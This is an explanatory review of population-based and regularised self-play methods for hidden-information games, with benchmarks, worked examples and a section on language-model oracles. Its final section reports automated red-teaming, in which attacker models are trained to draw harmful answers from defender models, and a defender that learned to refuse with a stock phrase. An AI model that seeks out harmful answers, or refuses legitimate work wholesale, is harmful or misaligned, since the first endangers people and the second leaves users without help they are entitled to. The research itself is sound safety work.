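Researchers have mostly had to choose between exact measurements in tiny games and matches between agents in large ones. Rudolph and colleagues find both unsatisfactory. Leduc poker has only 936 information states, so success there means learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, while a large game requires an agent to play well in situations it has never seen. Matches can mislead because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and researchers rarely use the same opponents.

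They therefore wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with millions of information states. It uses the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree, and each measurement takes under two minutes. The last column of the table gives the first player's average payoff at equilibrium, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Information states | First player's payoff |
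|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In the last four games, players can't see the opponent's pieces. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose another one, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

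Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. They chose PSRO to represent double oracle, neural fictitious self-play to represent fictitious play, and ESCHER to represent counterfactual regret minimisation. Three others were general policy-gradient methods, namely phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard choice for training single agents. The seventh, regularised Nash dynamics, is a more specialised policy-gradient method that DeepMind had used for the board game Stratego.

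They first tested 50 settings of each algorithm in each game. Most settings came from multiplying the default values by random powers of two, between 1/8 and 8. Each setting ran for 10 million steps with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The second round matters because results are noisy, so a setting can rank among the best of 50 partly by luck.

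The general policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics came close in some cases, and ESCHER was far behind everywhere. PSRO did poorly in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and both abrupt games. In Dark Hex, it found an exact equilibrium under several settings, but only with some seeds. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

Dark Hex may have suited PSRO because the first player has a strategy that wins without randomising, whatever the second player does, so one good policy is enough for the first player. The other three board games have no such strategy.

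Rudolph and colleagues also checked whether PSRO needed longer training for each policy. The table shows the 10th-percentile and median exploitability across the 50 settings, where lower is better. The maximum is 1, at which a best response wins every game.

| Game | 125–8,000 games per policy: best tenth | Median | 2,500–160,000 games per policy: best tenth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
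| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Training each policy for longer made the results worse, probably because PSRO could then add fewer policies within the fixed total of 10 million steps. In a separate check, magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. That check used trained opponents, so the true values may be higher, but the gap to PSRO is very large.

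### Why regularised self-play can settle down

All the successful methods in the benchmark train by self-play, which cycles in its simplest form. A small game that Kubíček and colleagues use shows why these methods can avoid cycling. Player 1 chooses a number x between −1 and 1, player 2 chooses y in the same range, and player 1 wins x · y from player 2. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

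Suppose both players keep adjusting their numbers in small steps of size η, each in the direction that raises their own payoff:

x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

Each step multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, it grows by 1% per step, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

Now suppose each player also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference point, r₁ for player 1 and r₂ for player 2:

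x ← x + η(y − α(x − r₁))

y ← y + η(−x − α(y − r₂))

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If both reference points are 0 and α = 0.2, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − 0.02)² + 0.01 ≈ 0.97, so the players now spiral inwards to the equilibrium.

In a real game the trainer doesn't know where the equilibrium is, so the reference point will be wrong. With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0, the players settle at about x = 0.02 and y = −0.10, about five times closer to equilibrium than the reference point. The trainer can then move the reference to the new point and repeat. Over three rounds, the distance to equilibrium falls from 0.5 to 0.098, 0.019 and then 0.004. Gradually lowering α is another way to remove the error.

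Magnetic mirror descent applies the same idea to action probabilities. In each situation, the new policy π maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_old)

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, ρ is the reference policy and π_old is the policy before the update. The first term seeks reward, the second keeps the policy near the reference and the third limits the size of each change. If ρ gives every action the same probability, the second term works like a bonus for randomness. With a fixed ρ of this kind, self-play aims at a quantal response equilibrium, the softened equilibrium that some meta-strategy solvers also use.

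Ordinary PPO has counterparts to all three terms, so Rudolph and colleagues expected it to do well too. They think earlier studies underrated it partly by using too small a bonus for randomness. The best average results came with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01.

Regularised Nash dynamics moves its reference policy from time to time, as in the example. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *NashPG*, using PPO-style updates. They prove that an idealised version gets closer to equilibrium every time the reference moves, provided the equilibrium gives every policy some probability. The practical version, NashPG, has no such guarantee. In Kuhn and Leduc poker it worked best at moderate values of α, because weaker penalties let noise disrupt training and stronger ones slowed progress.

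Regularised self-play now has some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The proof guarantees that at least one of the strategies produced during training comes close to that equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. It doesn't cover neural networks, and neither do PSRO's guarantees.

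A practical advantage is that the current network is itself the strategy, so the trainer needs neither a stored population nor a second network.

### Was the test fair to PSRO?

Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only five games, four of them similar, and only the original version of PSRO. They also tuned settings around particular defaults and stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving.

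The limit of 10 million steps is a serious handicap for PSRO. Kubíček and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically need hundreds of best responses. With 100 policies for each of the two players, each policy would get at most 50,000 steps of training. The tuning may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods, because their default bonus for randomness came from earlier research on similar games, while PSRO's defaults came from example programs. PSRO's response oracle was a deep Q-network, which learns action values and normally plays the action with the highest value, so PSRO could randomise only by mixing policies.

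But weak responses and short runs can't fully explain the older approaches' poor results. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 iterations. It solved Dark Hex, but its exploitability was 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Every version of counterfactual regret minimisation they tried reached 0.03 or less in all four games. Double oracle chooses its weights differently, so it might have done better than fictitious play, but they did not run it.

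The improved versions of PSRO might also do better, but none seems to have a published result on the five benchmark games as of December 2026. Rudolph and colleagues report that earlier papers on PSRO variants relied on Leduc poker, a tiny Battleship game and Liar's Dice with one die per player for exact measurements. The largest of these has about 25,000 information states, less than 1% of the number in the smallest benchmark game. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on poker, one-die Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* tested a solver written by a language model, and the hardest test was Liar's Dice with six-sided dice.

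Newer studies address some of the other objections. Yu and colleagues ran PSRO with a PPO oracle for 25 rounds of 10,000 updates each, and matched training budgets across methods where they could. Two of their games, Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, come from the benchmark. Population methods often improved more slowly than NashPG and sometimes never caught up. In three larger games, NashPG played 1,024 matches against each rival for each of five seeds. The table shows NashPG's average payoff, so a smaller number means a stronger rival. Payoffs in different games are not comparable.

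| Game | Against PSRO | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against regularised Nash dynamics | Against magnetic mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, five dice each | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 0.008 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| Battleship | 0.092 | 0.174 | 0.107 | 0.004 |

PSRO lost to NashPG in all three games, but in Battleship it did better than both neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics. A run of 25 rounds also gives PSRO a small population compared with the more than 100 policies that some runs in Leduc poker needed.

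Policy-gradient methods have since improved. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) tuned their baselines, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, until these beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues. A new method then reduced exploitability by more than another 15% on three of the five games. PPO estimates how good an action was partly from the random moves that followed it. Good players keep randomising in games with hidden information, so these estimates stay noisy. The new method instead averages over the possible later moves. Fan and Farina did not include PSRO in their comparison, but any version of it would now have to beat stronger baselines.

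Kubíček and colleagues recently compared PSRO with a regularised method in games where players choose from a continuous range, such as the size of a bet. The regularised method, which plays a mixture of a few bell curves in each situation, matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. With more training, however, PSRO came closer to equilibrium in some games, including sequential ones. Each new PSRO policy adds a bell curve to its mixture, so the mixture can become more detailed during training, while the regularised method uses a fixed number of curves. For most of the sequential games, the exploitability figures are estimates from trained opponents.

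A method can be less exploitable than its rivals and still be highly exploitable. In a two-player task in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO opponent trained until it stopped improving beat PSRO's policy 97% of the time on one side of the game and 88% on the other. The figures for independent PPO learners were 96% and 91%, so PSRO was about as exploitable as they were in that task.

In 2020, Pipeline PSRO produced the strongest program for Barrage Stratego, but regularised self-play has since produced the leading results in very large games with hidden information. Kubíček and colleagues credit such methods with superhuman play in full Stratego and in Generals.io, an online strategy game. On current evidence, a well-tuned policy-gradient method is a better first choice than PSRO for finding a single strategy that is hard to exploit in a two-player zero-sum game with a limited number of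 actions.

### When a population is useful for itself

Equilibrium strategies are hard to exploit, but they can fail to exploit weak opponents, and an agent that has met many weak players can do better against them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a pool of simple strategies and reads the history of earlier hands. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, it learned to exploit weak opponents, both those in its training pool and hand-written ones it had never met. It adjusted its play when it recognised a strong opponent. A test that hid the earlier hands from the agent showed that its gains came from using them.

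The pool in that experiment was written by hand, not generated by PSRO. PSRO also produces a pool as a by-product, and its 2017 results against fixed poker players suggest that training against such a pool helps in a similar way. For this purpose the pool should include weak and unusual players, but a Nash solver tends to give them no weight. Equal weights or a guaranteed minimum weight for each policy would therefore make more sense.

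Populations can also help to test agents trained by other methods, because opponents with different styles can reveal weaknesses that an agent's own earlier versions do not. In early runs of Kubíček and colleagues' poker agent, later versions kept beating earlier ones while doing much worse against Slumbot, a strong poker program from outside the project. The agent had stopped trying some bets in self-play, and its replies to those bets had got worse.

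A varied PSRO population could supply test opponents in games that have no program like Slumbot. The payoff matrix would also show which styles the agent does badly against, which an average win rate does not show. But an agent that beats every policy in the population may still lose to a strategy outside it. Training a new opponent against the frozen agent, as PSRO's response oracle does, searches for such a strategy directly.

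## What happens when language models write or play the policies?

PSRO's response oracle can be any procedure that finds a good reply to the opponent's mixture. Some researchers have replaced reinforcement learning with a language model that writes the reply as code. Others use language models to design the meta-strategy solver, or treat the models themselves as the players.

### Writing the next policy as a program

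*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps PSRO's loop for symmetric zero-sum games and changes only the oracle. At each iteration, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives a prompt with the rules of the game, the required program format and a description of the opponents in the equilibrium mixture. The model returns a Python program, which joins the population. The program can keep records during a match and use them to adapt to its opponent.

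The opponents are programs too, so the prompt can include their code, but it gets longer as the population grows. To shorten it, a language model can summarise in words what each program does. The prompt can also be limited to opponents above a minimum weight, or to the five with the largest weights. The minimum weight often left only one opponent in the prompt, and Hennes and colleagues suspect that the new program then fitted that opponent too closely and was brittle against the rest.

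They tried three ways of producing the program:

- The model writes it in one attempt.
- The program plays against the mixture. If it loses on average, the model sees the score and revises the program, up to ten times, until it at least breaks even.
- AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, keeps many programs at once and has the language model modify the better ones. The score is the average payoff against the mixture.

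### Results in two repeated games

The first test was 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 hand-written programs from programming competitions held around 2000. A good player can detect patterns in how most of these programs play. The table shows the average result against all 43, the largest loss to any one opponent, and the average minus that loss. A player who chooses at random scores about 0 on all three.

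| Method | Average result | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, revised, from the code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Programs, evolutionary search, from summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Programs, one attempt, from summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Programs, one attempt, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
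| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Regret minimiser trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The programs did far better than PSRO with reinforcement learning, but that was a weak baseline because it did worse than random play. The regret minimiser, whose results come from an earlier study, had a smaller worst loss and a better overall score than any of the programs. The best version in the table was the best of 14 that Hennes and colleagues tested on the same 43 opponents, so part of its lead over the other versions may be luck.

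The language model wrote programs that won on average even without any information about its opponents. It had probably learned good strategies for this game from its training data, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge. The description of the opponents mainly reduced the worst loss.

The second test was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents. One plays a strategy that is near equilibrium for a single hand, one always calls, and one folds whenever it can. The table shows average winnings per match.

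| Method | Against near-equilibrium play | Against always calling | Against always folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, evolutionary search | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| Programs, revised | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| Programs, one attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

Here a stronger search clearly helped against the strongest opponent. The evolved programs also won far more than the equilibrium strategy did against the player who always calls, because they learned that player's habit during the match.

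A finished program plays without calling the language model again. The player that uses a language model to choose every move needs 1,000 calls per match, as listed in the first table.

### What readable policies make possible

The best poker program estimates how often the opponent folds and compares the expected value of each action. Suppose the pot holds 4 units, nobody has bet in this round, a raise costs 4, and the program has a 20% chance of winning at the end. Checking is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the opponent folds with probability f, the program values a raise at

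4f + (1 − f)(0.2 × 12 − 4) = 5.6f − 1.6

It therefore bluffs when it estimates that the opponent folds more than 43% of the time. Against the player who always calls, f falls towards 0 and it stops bluffing. A reader can also see that the formula has a weakness, because it ignores re-raises.

The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score gets 32 times the vote. The published code has a bug in the predictor that is meant to infer how the opponent predicts the program's moves. In one case, it looks up the wrong kind of key in a table, so it finds nothing and makes no prediction.

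The language model's comments are less reliable than its code. In the poker program, they describe a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. Anyone verifying such a policy has to read the code and ignore the comments.

### The effect on the guarantee

Playing a program against the mixture measures what that program earns, but there is no way to measure what the best possible program would earn. PSRO's error bound therefore can't be calculated, just as with neural networks. Another problem is that the revision loop stops when the program breaks even. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy in the equilibrium mixture already breaks even against that mixture, so a copy of one of those policies would end the loop.

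Exploitability is also unknown in both games because Hennes and colleagues measured losses only against fixed opponents. A small loss to an equilibrium player doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, "always rock" breaks even on average against the equilibrium player.

In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026), one player writes programs that solve optimisation problems, such as finding a short delivery route, and the other writes programs that generate hard problems. The problem-writer's payoff is the relative gap between the solution and a reference value, so a route of length 110 gives it 0.1 when the reference is 100. Both populations of programs grow for eight iterations, with a language model and an evolutionary search as the oracle. Ke, Li and colleagues estimate exploitability by searching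 for new programs that do well against the current mixtures.

This method produced solvers that generalised better on three kinds of problem than solvers from the same search with a fixed source of problems. Ke and colleagues estimate NashConv from the programs that their oracle finds, so the estimate can be too low.

### Language models that design the solver

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* used AlphaEvolve to improve the meta-strategy solver. The search started from a solver that weights all policies equally, and it could change the code that computes the training target and the code that picks the final mixture. It scored each candidate by exploitability after running PSRO on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice.

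The result, SHOR-PSRO, combines a form of regret matching with a bias towards the policies that currently earn most. The weight of this bias falls from 0.3 to 0.05 over 75 iterations. SHOR-PSRO also gives a small bonus to rarely used policies and uses different settings for the final mixture.

The researchers then removed the parts one at a time and tested each version on 14 other games. Without regret matching, exploitability was typically about 18 times as high. Removing the pull or the gradual changes very slightly improved results on the new games, so these parts were probably overfitted to the four games used in the search.

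They therefore wrote a simpler solver by hand, PM-PSRO. It works like regret matching but compares each policy's payoff with the plain average over the population instead of the current mixture's payoff. Suppose the population consists of A and B from the A-B-C game and both players currently choose B. Against B, A earns −1 and B earns 0. Regret matching adds −1 to A's running total and 0 to B's, while PM-PSRO subtracts the average of −0.5 from each payoff and so adds −0.5 and 0.5. The solver averages the weights over all steps and takes more steps as the population grows.

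On the 14 new games, PM-PSRO's exploitability was typically about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's. Both ranked in the top three in all 18 games, with the lowest exploitability in 12. They also beat uniform weights, alpha-rank, projected replicator dynamics and regret matching on thousands of random three- to five-player games unlike any used in the search.

These results come from a single run of the search, and 11 of the 14 new games belong to the same families as the first four. All the tests used exact best responses, so they don't show how the solvers perform with the errors of reinforcement learning. Neither solver has a convergence proof. The search let candidates compute best responses in the full game, but PM-PSRO uses only the payoff matrix. Zhang and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to PM-PSRO, so on some games it fails or has to add every policy.

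### Language models as the players

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO to safety training in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. One population of language models, the attackers, tries to get harmful answers from the other, the defenders, which try to answer safely. Each game is a three-round conversation. A separate model trained on human judgments scores how harmful the defender's answers are. The attacker's reward is this score, and the defender's reward is its negative. Each new model is trained by reinforcement learning against the Nash mixture of the other population, over about 20,000 conversations.

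Attackers also receive a reward for varying their attacks. In earlier work with a fixed defender, two kinds of request made up 78% of an attacker's output. *DACE* (2026) defines variety explicitly by sorting attacks into 120 types, each combining one of 12 risk categories with one of 10 styles.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with training against one fixed opponent. A positive score means that the attacker won:

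| Attacker | Defender | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

Models trained against a single opponent beat that opponent but lost to models from the populations. Attackers from later iterations were also more successful against publicly available models that were not used in training. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attacker from iteration 12 had a success rate of 13% in the third round, compared with 3% for both the attacker from iteration 5 and the one trained against a fixed defender.

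NashConv, measured in units of the harm score, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. Ma and colleagues calculated it from the payoffs between trained models, so it covers only attacks found during their training. It also depends on the scoring model, which rated some ordinary political headlines as highly harmful when another widely used detector did not flag them. Refusing to answer scored well, and the defender learned to refuse with a stock phrase. In a game that scores only safety, a defender that refuses everything cannot be exploited, so low exploitability does not mean that a model is useful.

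*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together and proves that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. If any prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would then do better by switching to a policy that is always safe.

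The same reasoning gives a bound for approximate equilibria. Suppose a safe answer scores 0 for the defender and an unsafe one −1, and let V be the defender's current average. If the defender answers some prompt unsafely with probability p, an attacker who always sent that prompt would gain V + p. A defender who always answered safely would gain −V. Therefore

NashConv ≥ (V + p) + (−V) = p

A true NashConv of 0.01 would mean that no prompt gets an unsafe answer more than 1% of the time. But computing the true value requires finding the best attack among all possible prompts, and a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts 20 pieces long. Researchers can therefore only estimate NashConv with trained attackers, and an estimate of 0.01 doesn't give the same guarantee.

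The theorem also depends on the game being zero-sum. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the two models separate rewards, so a Nash equilibrium need not constrain how the defender answers prompts that the attacker never sends. *MAGIC* therefore aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender answers every prompt optimally.

Other recent work supports training the attacker and defender together. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), freezing the attacker raised the success rate of attacks on the finished defender by 12.8%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) produced an attacker about as successful as strong attack methods that adapt to their target. Its defender resisted this attacker fairly well, but the two had trained against each other, so this is weak evidence of robustness to other attackers.

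The comparisons by Ma and colleagues and in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* show that training against an opponent that keeps improving works better than training against a fixed one. They don't show that a stored population is better than plain self-play, in which both models keep learning. Showing that would require giving both methods the same amount of training and testing them against attackers that neither had trained against.
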